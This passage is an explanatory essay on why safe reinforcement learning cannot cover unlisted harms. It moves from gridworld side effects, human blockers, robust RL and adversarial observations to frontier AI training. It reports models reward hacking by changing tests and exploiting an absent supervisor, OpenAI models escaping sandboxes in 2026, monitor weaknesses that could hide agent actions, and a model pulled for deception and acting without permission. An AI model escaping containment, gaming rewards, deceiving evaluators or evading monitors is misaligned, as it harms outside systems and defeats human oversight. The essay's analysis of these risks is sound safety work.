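An unlisted harm affects neither the reward nor the cost, so two policies that differ only in that harm score the same in a constrained MDP. If the harmful policy earns slightly more reward, training favors it. Suppose the robot saves a minute, worth 1 point, by pushing the trolley aside, where it blocks an exit. The robot gains that point whether the blocked exit inconveniences nobody or traps a hundred people in a fire.

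A stricter limit on collisions doesn't protect against a risk that wasn't specified, and it can make that risk worse. If the robot has to keep away from busy corridors, it will more often use the back corridor where the trolley stands.

Wachi and colleagues list seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and all of them start from a given cost function or a given set of unsafe states. A Seldonian test needs such a definition too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the test also assumes that returning "No Solution Found" is safe. This assumption is wrong if the current policy is already doing harm.

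In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small games that show how agents handle harms that their reward leaves out. In each game, the agent moves around a grid and learns from a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* scores what the designers wanted. In the game about side effects, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. If it takes the direct route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck, and the performance function subtracts 10 points.

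In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route earns a visible reward of 45 but is truly worth 35, while a detour that keeps the box movable earns 43 and is worth 43. An agent that maximises the visible reward takes the direct route, doing 10 points of harm to gain 2. It would do so however large the harm was, because the visible reward doesn't include it.

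Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both earned high rewards and ignored the harm to the box. Leike and colleagues write that this was to be expected, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for handling this kind of problem.

Language models can make the same mistake without any training on the game. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models from 2025, since overtaken by newer ones, on text versions of the games. The prompts showed the board and the possible moves but did not mention the goal or any danger. In the box game, the models' visible scores were on average 6 to 10 points higher than their hidden scores. If the penalty is at most 10, as in the 2017 game, even the smallest gap means that the model left the box in an irreversible position in more than 60 per cent of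 episodes, though Çağatan and Zhao don't treat the gap as large.

They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on four of the games, but not on the box game. One of the four has a shortcut across a forbidden tile. The visible score subtracts 30 points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, while the hidden score subtracts 30 for every crossing. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one, in a run that stopped before training had fully converged. An agent that crossed the tile every time the supervisor was away would have the same average gap of 15 points. Before training, the models did badly on both scores and showed no such gap. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor more detailed feedback on each step stopped models from learning the shortcut.

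Training did help in a game where the agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge that moves between training and testing. An agent that copes better with a moved bridge earns more reward, so training encourages it to adapt. But nothing in training encourages an agent to correct a reward that leaves out a harm. Leike and colleagues had predicted a difference of this kind.

The penalty for a harm can also be too small even when the visible and hidden scores are the same. In a game set on an island, entering the water ends the episode. Most of the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained learned to head for the water, because a quick end lost them fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal.

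### Penalties for side effects

Designers could avoid listing every harm by penalising all unnecessary changes to the environment. Early proposals compared the state of the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the difference.

Leike and colleagues point out that the penalty under this *inaction baseline* discourages deliveries too, because the parcel would stay undelivered if the robot did nothing. The robot might even deliver a parcel, collect its 10 points and then carry the parcel back to the dock to undo its effect on the world.

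The designer also has to choose which variables to compare and how to measure the difference. If the variables include the positions of people and furniture but not whether exits are clear, blocking an exit with a trolley counts only as moving the trolley a metre. The designer has replaced a list of harms with a list of variables, which can be incomplete in the same way.

Another proposal is to penalise actions that the agent can't reverse. This would protect the box in the corner. But the robot could still block the fire exit with the trolley during a fire, because it can move the trolley away afterwards. It might also refuse to deliver a birthday cake, since nobody can restore a cake once people have eaten it.

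A later method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises changes in what the agent could still achieve. The designer gives the agent a set of $n$ auxiliary goals besides its task. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

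Pushing a box into a corner makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves moving the box, so the agent is penalized even if no goal mentions corners. However, the penalty measures only the agent's own abilities. If a robot bruises a visitor's ankle or films a private conversation, it can still pursue its goals as well as before, so the penalty may be close to zero.

An agent can also treat its reward function as incomplete evidence of what people want. Leike and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that infers which rewards the designer could have meant and makes the agent cautious where those rewards differ. A robot trained on dry floors would then avoid a wet landing, because its reward was not designed for wet floors. As of 2017, the method had shown promise only on toy problems, and it was unclear how to keep such an agent from being too cautious to do its task well.

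### Constraints learned from people and from warnings

People often follow rules they have never written down, and an agent may be able to learn these rules by watching them. Suppose a robot knows that the shortest route to an office crosses a certain corridor, but a human courier always takes a detour that is a minute longer. The robot can infer that some rule forbids using the corridor. Methods that learn constraints from demonstrations search for the rules that best explain why a competent person gives up reward.

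Learning rules from demonstrations works only when following a rule makes the demonstrator give up a better option. If the courier's best route never passes the fire exit, his demonstrations are the same whether or not he would be willing to block it. Demonstrations can also fit more than one rule. The courier may avoid the corridor because its floor is fragile, because somebody works there at night or because he dislikes the smell. A robot that guesses the wrong reason may avoid the corridor but drive across a fragile floor elsewhere.

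Leike and colleagues write that an agent can also exploit a learned reward that is slightly wrong where people gave too little feedback.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* requires agents to discover dangers from experience. The agents read a description of how things move in the game, but it never mentions what is dangerous. A single bit of information warns them of danger. The paper uses five of the 2017 games and five text scenarios with similar dangers, including a database migration and a compliance review. A one-bit warning is much easier to give than a full description of the danger, but someone or something still has to recognise the danger to give it. A warning that comes after the action is also too late to prevent the first accident.

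### A person who blocks catastrophes

A person watching the agent can stop a harm that nobody listed in advance, if they recognise it in time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this with three Atari games. For about the first four and a half hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training.

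The catastrophes were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders* and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Many real tasks are harder, because a person who sees a robot slide towards the stairs may have no action left that would stop it.

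The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Pong* it also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing the catastrophe.

An agent that received a large penalty for catastrophes but was not blocked from causing them never stopped. In *Pong*, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay on after training.

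*Road Runner* was harder because an agent can earn more points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. This corner looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not prevent the agent from dying there.

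Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for an agent with no oversight but still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The time a person has to spend watching is

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In *Pong*, 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 examples come to about four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. An overseer who started with such an agent would have had to watch for 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might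 need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. So the better an agent already is at avoiding a catastrophe, the longer it takes to collect examples of it.

More recent work on robots reduces the labour by automating more of the oversight. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), earlier systems that combine reinforcement learning with human takeovers generally require the operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* uses an agent that learns when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back. A person can still take over as an external safety backstop, which matters because a learned overseer, like the Blocker, may not detect a danger that looks unlike its training data.

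### Preparing for the worst floor

Robust reinforcement learning deals with disturbances. Like robust shielding, it uses a robust MDP, but here the agent looks for the policy with the highest return in the worst environment of the given set $\mathcal P$. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

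where $\inf$ means the lowest value over the set. If that value is 40, the policy has an expected return of at least 40 in every environment in $\mathcal P$. The formula promises nothing about an environment outside the set.

A wider set covers more environments but makes the agent less useful. Suppose the robot can see people only when they are 50 cm away and must always be able to stop in time. If its brakes slow it by $B$ metres per second every second, its highest safe speed is $\sqrt{B}$ metres per second. The specified range of 1 to 4 therefore limits it to 1 metre per second, although it could safely go twice as fast on the best floor. If the designers extend the range down to 0.25, the limit is half a metre per second. If they extend it to 0.01 to allow for ice, the limit is 10 cm per second all year, and with no lower limit on $B$, the robot can't move at all.

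Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, describe a set based on data, which contains every distribution close enough to the measured one $\hat P$:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\left\{P:\ \sum_{s'}\left|P(s')-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right|\le\psi_{s,a}\right\}.$$

If the robot has slipped in 2 per cent of its tries and $\psi$ is 0.04, the set includes slip rates of up to 4 per cent, because raising the chance of slipping by 0.02 also lowers the chance of not slipping by 0.02, and the two changes add up to 0.04. With more data, the designers can make $\psi$ smaller.

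Bossens and Bishop's algorithm, E4, keeps the expected cost within its limit for the worst environment in the set. It explores little-known states only while it can expect to return to known ones without exceeding the limit, and otherwise switches to an escape policy. Bossens and Bishop prove that E4 stays within the limit throughout learning with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a manageable number of steps.

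The proof assumes an environment without traps, so E4 can handle uncertainty about how often the robot slips, but not a one-way ramp that leaves it stuck in a storeroom. E4 also respects only the constraints that the user defines, so planning for the worst floor conditions does not protect a fire exit that those constraints leave out.

The lava game shows what can happen when a disturbance lies outside the training conditions. Leike and colleagues moved the bridge by one cell after training. Their agents' average returns in the new layout were −72.5 and −78.5, whereas a successful crossing earns about 40. Some ran straight into the lava. The designers could have included moved bridges in training, but then they would have needed a different change to test how the agents handle the unexpected.

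Another approach trains a second policy to choose the environment's settings so that the agent gets as little reward as possible. This can find bad combinations that a designer would not have thought of, but the second policy can change only the settings it has been given. If it can change the floor's friction but not the weight of the parcel, the robot never learns about tipping over. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also note that it is hard to keep the two policies evenly matched.

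### Small changes to what the agent sees

An agent can be safe in every environment its designers considered and still become dangerous if its observations are slightly wrong. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this on agents trained with a version of PPO-Lagrangian. The agents controlled simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that had to run or circle without leaving a safe area. The running tasks also had a speed limit. An attacker could change each observation by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ but did not change the environment.

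Without an attack, the agents' average costs were below 5 in all six tasks. Under the attack that maximised *reward*, they ranged from 20 to 184. The running car's cost rose from 0.16 to 184 and its reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who judged it by its reward would have thought it was doing better than usual.

Raising a constrained agent's reward is dangerous because the agent already has the best reward it can get within its cost limit, so any policy with a higher reward must break the limit. Liu and colleagues also prove, for a slightly broadened class of policies, that the best policy reaches the cost limit whenever breaking it would increase reward, which leaves no margin for error. By contrast, an attack that earlier researchers had designed to reduce reward often failed to raise costs, because it kept the agents away from the risky areas.

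The damage depends on how sharply the policy reacts to its observations. Let $L$ limit how much the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation. For an agent with cost limit $d$ and costs of at most 1 per step, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost under attack is at most

$$d+2L\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

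where $p$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=25$, the bound is below the largest possible cost of 100 only if $L\epsilon$ is less than about 0.002. For the car's $\epsilon$ of 0.05, $L$ would have to be about 0.04, which means that the car could hardly react to what it sees.

Liu and colleagues defended agents by attacking them during training. Under the two strongest attacks, these agents' average costs were at most about 13, and often below 5. But without an attack, they earned 10 to 56 per cent less reward than the undefended agents.

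If such an agent stays within its limit under the most harmful change of size $\epsilon$, it also does so under every other change of that size. In practice the attacks only approximate the most harmful change, and the tests used the same $\epsilon$ as the training. The defence doesn't cover larger errors, so a robot trained for camera errors of 5 cm has no protection when a visitor moves a marker by 2 metres. Liu and colleagues add that their training could be expensive for real robots, since the robots have to be attacked while they collect data, and might be unstable in complex problems.

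### A few false records

An attacker can also tamper with the data that a safety test relies on. In the earlier Seldonian example, where the robot was allowed to bump into people on at most 5 per cent of deliveries, the $t$-test passes a robot with 39 bumps in 1,000 deliveries and fails one with 40. So recording one bump as a clean delivery can change the result. A false record can have a much larger effect when importance sampling gives it the weight of thousands.

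Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied the worst an attacker could do to such tests. They found that a couple of Seldonian methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records, and that for several algorithms a single corrupted record was enough to violate the safety guarantee badly. They trace this to the assumption that the data contain no errors, missing entries or malicious changes. An ordinary mistake, such as a faulty sensor recording the wrong distance, can therefore cause the same problem as an attack.

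The new algorithm, demonstrated on a grid world and a simulation of diabetes treatment, keeps its guarantee if the user knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. But the user has to supply that limit, and the records themselves may not show how many have changed. If the limit is five and an attacker changes six records, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why nobody can check the list from inside

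Designers can add risks to the list. A hazard analysis of the delivery robot would involve cleaners, receptionists and a fire officer, and one of them would probably mention the fire exit. The designers could then add a cost for blocking it.

The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when no part of a vehicle has failed, for example when low sun degrades a camera's image. It groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, so one category is *unknown unsafe scenarios*. Developers try to shrink this category through analysis and testing, then reduce the risk of each hazard they find.

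A method for identifying hazards helps designers protect against more than what they happen to think of, but it cannot show that their list is complete. A list of 50 hazards looks the same whether the building contains 50 or 500. A designer can check that the robot handles every item and that no two items contradict each other, but neither check reveals a missing item. The same is true of an AI company's list of capability thresholds.

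Evidence of missing items has to come from outside the list. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the first team found about two thirds of all hazards, since it found 20 of the second team's 30. That suggests a total of 60, and the two lists together contain only 50. This estimate is useful, but the teams still don't know what the ten missing hazards are or whether one of them could kill someone. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because some hazards are hard for everyone to see, just as some inputs were hard for all the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

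A finite operating record cannot rule out new kinds of hazard. If robots work for 3,000 hours without encountering one, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that new kinds appear at most once per 1,000 hours. A hundred robots working ten hours a day could still encounter a new kind every day. The record also includes only hazards that somebody noticed. Leike and colleagues likewise say that their games can show that a safety problem exists but cannot prove that there are none.

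People who know the setting can sometimes notice risks that a specification leaves out. The NeurIPS meta-review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper (2020) suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical safety guarantee does not replace a particular field's safety requirements; for example, a diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. Likewise, a building manager who reads that the robot's guarantee covers collisions, a range of floors and camera errors of up to 5 cm can ask about the fire exits, which she would have no reason to do if the seller told her only that the robot was "safe".

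## How do these limits appear in the training of frontier AI models?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, also learn partly by trial and error. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then sets it tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and gives it tools for running commands, editing files or looking things up. In MDP terms, the state is everything the model has read and written so far, an action is the next piece of text or use of a tool, and the policy is the model itself.

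Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one repair. A grader, often a program that runs tests on the repaired code, gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to the others. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for the successful attempts and −0.25 for the rest. It then makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If an attempt passed only because the model had changed the tests, training also makes changing the tests more likely. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted.

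Each attempt takes place in a *sandbox*, a computing environment with its own files and few or no connections to anything else. Afterwards, the developer's software deletes the sandbox and starts the next attempt from a clean copy, so a model that wipes the disk does no lasting damage. The reset makes every mistake reversible, so it serves the same purpose as assuming that the environment is ergodic.

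But a reset undoes only what stayed inside. Let $x$ be the state of the sandbox and $y$ the state of everything outside it. A reset changes

$$(x,y)\quad\text{to}\quad(x_0,y),$$

where $x_0$ is the clean copy. If the agent can affect only $x$, every attempt starts from the same place. If it copies data to another company's computer, deleting the sandbox leaves the copy where it is. The reset doesn't undo what the model has learned either. If an attempt earned its reward by leaving the sandbox, the update makes leaving more likely next time. The developer can go back to an earlier saved version of the model, but first somebody has to notice.

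As with the robot's rare falls, small risks add up over a long run. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of reaching an outside system, there would be a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of five million attempts would reach one. The chance per attempt may also rise during training as the model becomes more skilled.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their environment and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

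The same post shows how a list of risks had shaped OpenAI's monitoring. The company had focused on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and the July incident began in an evaluation. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

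In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system flagged the event within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

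Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about the routes the agents tried, but it does not rule out others. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to the Straits Times article, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

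Testing a sandbox in this way is a form of exploration, since a test agent that succeeds has escaped. In voluntary guidance published on 16 October, US security and standards agencies therefore recommended using AI systems for such tests only where actions outside their task could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

OpenAI also ran its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July incident and estimated that the first alert would have come about 30 minutes after the models left their environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. But the engineers already knew about this incident when they improved the monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would work on a new one. The 15-minute alert in September is better evidence because nobody had staged the event, though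 it is only one case.

Even fast monitoring leaves an agent time to act. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and gave its staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Control Room shortens the time needed to stop a job, but it does not help staff notice a problem or decide how to respond, and no shutdown reverses what an agent has already done in the outside world.

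### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, that documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development as well as release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

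A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that continuing poses no unacceptable risk to anyone outside the company. To support it, the developer could argue that training does not teach the model to seek access it was not given, that the sandbox would contain the model if it did so anyway, and that staff would stop the run in time if the sandbox failed. OpenAI's guidelines address the same three points under the headings of alignment training, containment and monitoring.

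According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that agents and people check training tasks for flaws, and that graders penalise models that exploit those flaws. They also recommend that automated graders not see the model's written reasoning. If graders rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write it regardless of what it was doing, and people who check the reasoning for signs of trouble could no longer rely on it. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use after training.

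Other rules concern the people in charge. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a dissent report in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs. This last rule is valuable because it allows for the assumptions turning out to be false, whereas the delivery robot's basic shield stops protecting it once the shield's model is wrong.

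Some evidence in a safety case can be close to exact. An engineer can check, for example, that nobody can overwrite the record of what an agent did. The claims that matter most are usually estimates. Suppose that a model would try to leave its sandbox 1,000 times during a run. Test agents have made 3,000 attempts without getting out, and the monitor has caught all of 300 staged escapes. By the rule of three, at 95 per cent confidence for each figure, at most 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed and the monitor misses at most 1 per cent of escapes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the expected number of undetected escapes is at most

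$$1{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.01=0.01.$$

If instead the monitor misses exactly the escapes that succeed, perhaps because escaping and avoiding detection take the same skill, the expected number could be as high as 1. The calculation also relies on a guess of 1,000 attempts and assumes that the test agents behave like the model in training, which is doubtful if that model is more capable.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can compensate if another fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and should not rely on sandboxing alone. But layers can share weaknesses, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Models that learned from similar data may miss the same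 problems.

Raj reports that by November, researchers at OpenAI had to link an approved safety case to every job in which a model acts as an agent. About six weeks earlier, safety cases had been only an aspiration. The protection this requirement gives depends on what the reviewers approve.

### A limit on a learned cost

The claim that a model has learned to behave well depends on how developers measure good behaviour. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the theory of constrained MDPs directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. A single score has to trade helpfulness against harm, so they asked people to judge the two separately. They used these judgements to train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, whose output is positive for harmful answers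 and negative for harmless ones.

For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the language model then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right]\le d,$$

where $d$ is zero or slightly below. A Lagrangian method adjusts the fine for cost during training. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, Dai and colleagues trained for three rounds and collected new judgements along the way. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent, while the answers also became more helpful. This was a large improvement for a model of that time, but it left about one answer in 40 harmful.

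The limit on expected cost has the same weakness here as for the delivery robot. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8 and the model meets the limit. Extra caution on harmless questions can make up for a very harmful answer. Rectified Policy Optimization, a method that Peng, Guo and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by counting negative costs as zero. The average in the example then rises to 1, which exceeds the limit.

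The costs are estimates too. If the cost model wrongly gives a dangerous answer a score of −1, the algorithm treats it as harmless and will favour such answers if they earn a high reward. The people whose judgements trained the cost model worked from 14 categories of harm, so the model may assign no cost to a harm outside them.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. The 2025 paper on high-confidence safety constraints extends it by training a model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit and then applying a Seldonian test. The test accounts for random variation in the sample, but it measures cost with the learned cost model, so it cannot correct that model's mistakes. The paper's experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

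OpenAI recommends that graders penalise cheating. This is closer to adding a fixed penalty to the reward than to setting a separate limit on cheating, so developers again have to find the right penalty size.

### The companies' lists

Companies must also decide which dangers are serious enough to delay or stop a model. Their safety frameworks name areas of risk and set *capability thresholds* for them, levels of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The table lists the risk areas in the 2025 editions.

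| Company | Areas with thresholds | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Company safety councils review a response plan |
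| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Stricter safeguards; for automated research, also a case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptably low |

*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares these editions. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported the same month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

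Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached this level, and on 1 September, after more tests, that it had. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model may also fail only because the testers did not find the right way to draw the ability out. The early policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares therefore include evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities.

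An internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So the protection depends partly on what other companies do.

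Risks without a threshold receive less formal treatment. OpenAI tracks a risk under its *Preparedness Framework* only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition sensibly gives priority to traps, but requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude a serious danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI puts some such risks, including models that undermine safeguards, in a separate group for research. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise listed cyber operations for investigation, without a formal threshold.

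The thresholds also mostly concern what a model can do, whereas the incidents of 2026 depended on what models did without instructions. The US agencies' guidance defines an incident more broadly, as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit policies. This lets an operator report an action that no explicit rule covered, but someone still has to recognise it as a violation.

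A company can also act on a danger for which it has set no threshold. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision was encouraging, but it depended on people taking the test results seriously, because no rule required them to stop.

### How much rigour is possible

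OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all cybersecurity misuse without severely limiting defensive uses. This resembles the problem of the robot that must stop at any distance from the stairs, since a model that refused all requests about security flaws would be little help to people who fix them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, argues that the company is not careful enough. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wants the layers of redundancy and slow planning found in nuclear plants and busy airports, but believes the rush from one launch to the next prevents this. He also worries that models may recognise when their alignment is being tested, behave well, and then act differently in real use. If so, more tests of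 the same kind would not strengthen the safety case.

Robinson and OpenAI agree that AI development lacks the rigour of nuclear power, but they emphasise different causes. A company can do much about haste by slowing down, but if the main problem is that new abilities lead to behaviour nobody can predict, extra time helps only if researchers use it to find better methods. The events of 2026 support both explanations. OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses when it stopped training to look for them, yet the September incident happened after the August pause and the resulting improvements.

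The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but considers it far better than existing practice if the company carries it out in full. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to help the industry develop technical standards, but is not trying to impose requirements.

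A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes a proposal for common limits that developers could pass only after showing their safeguards were adequate. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal did not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
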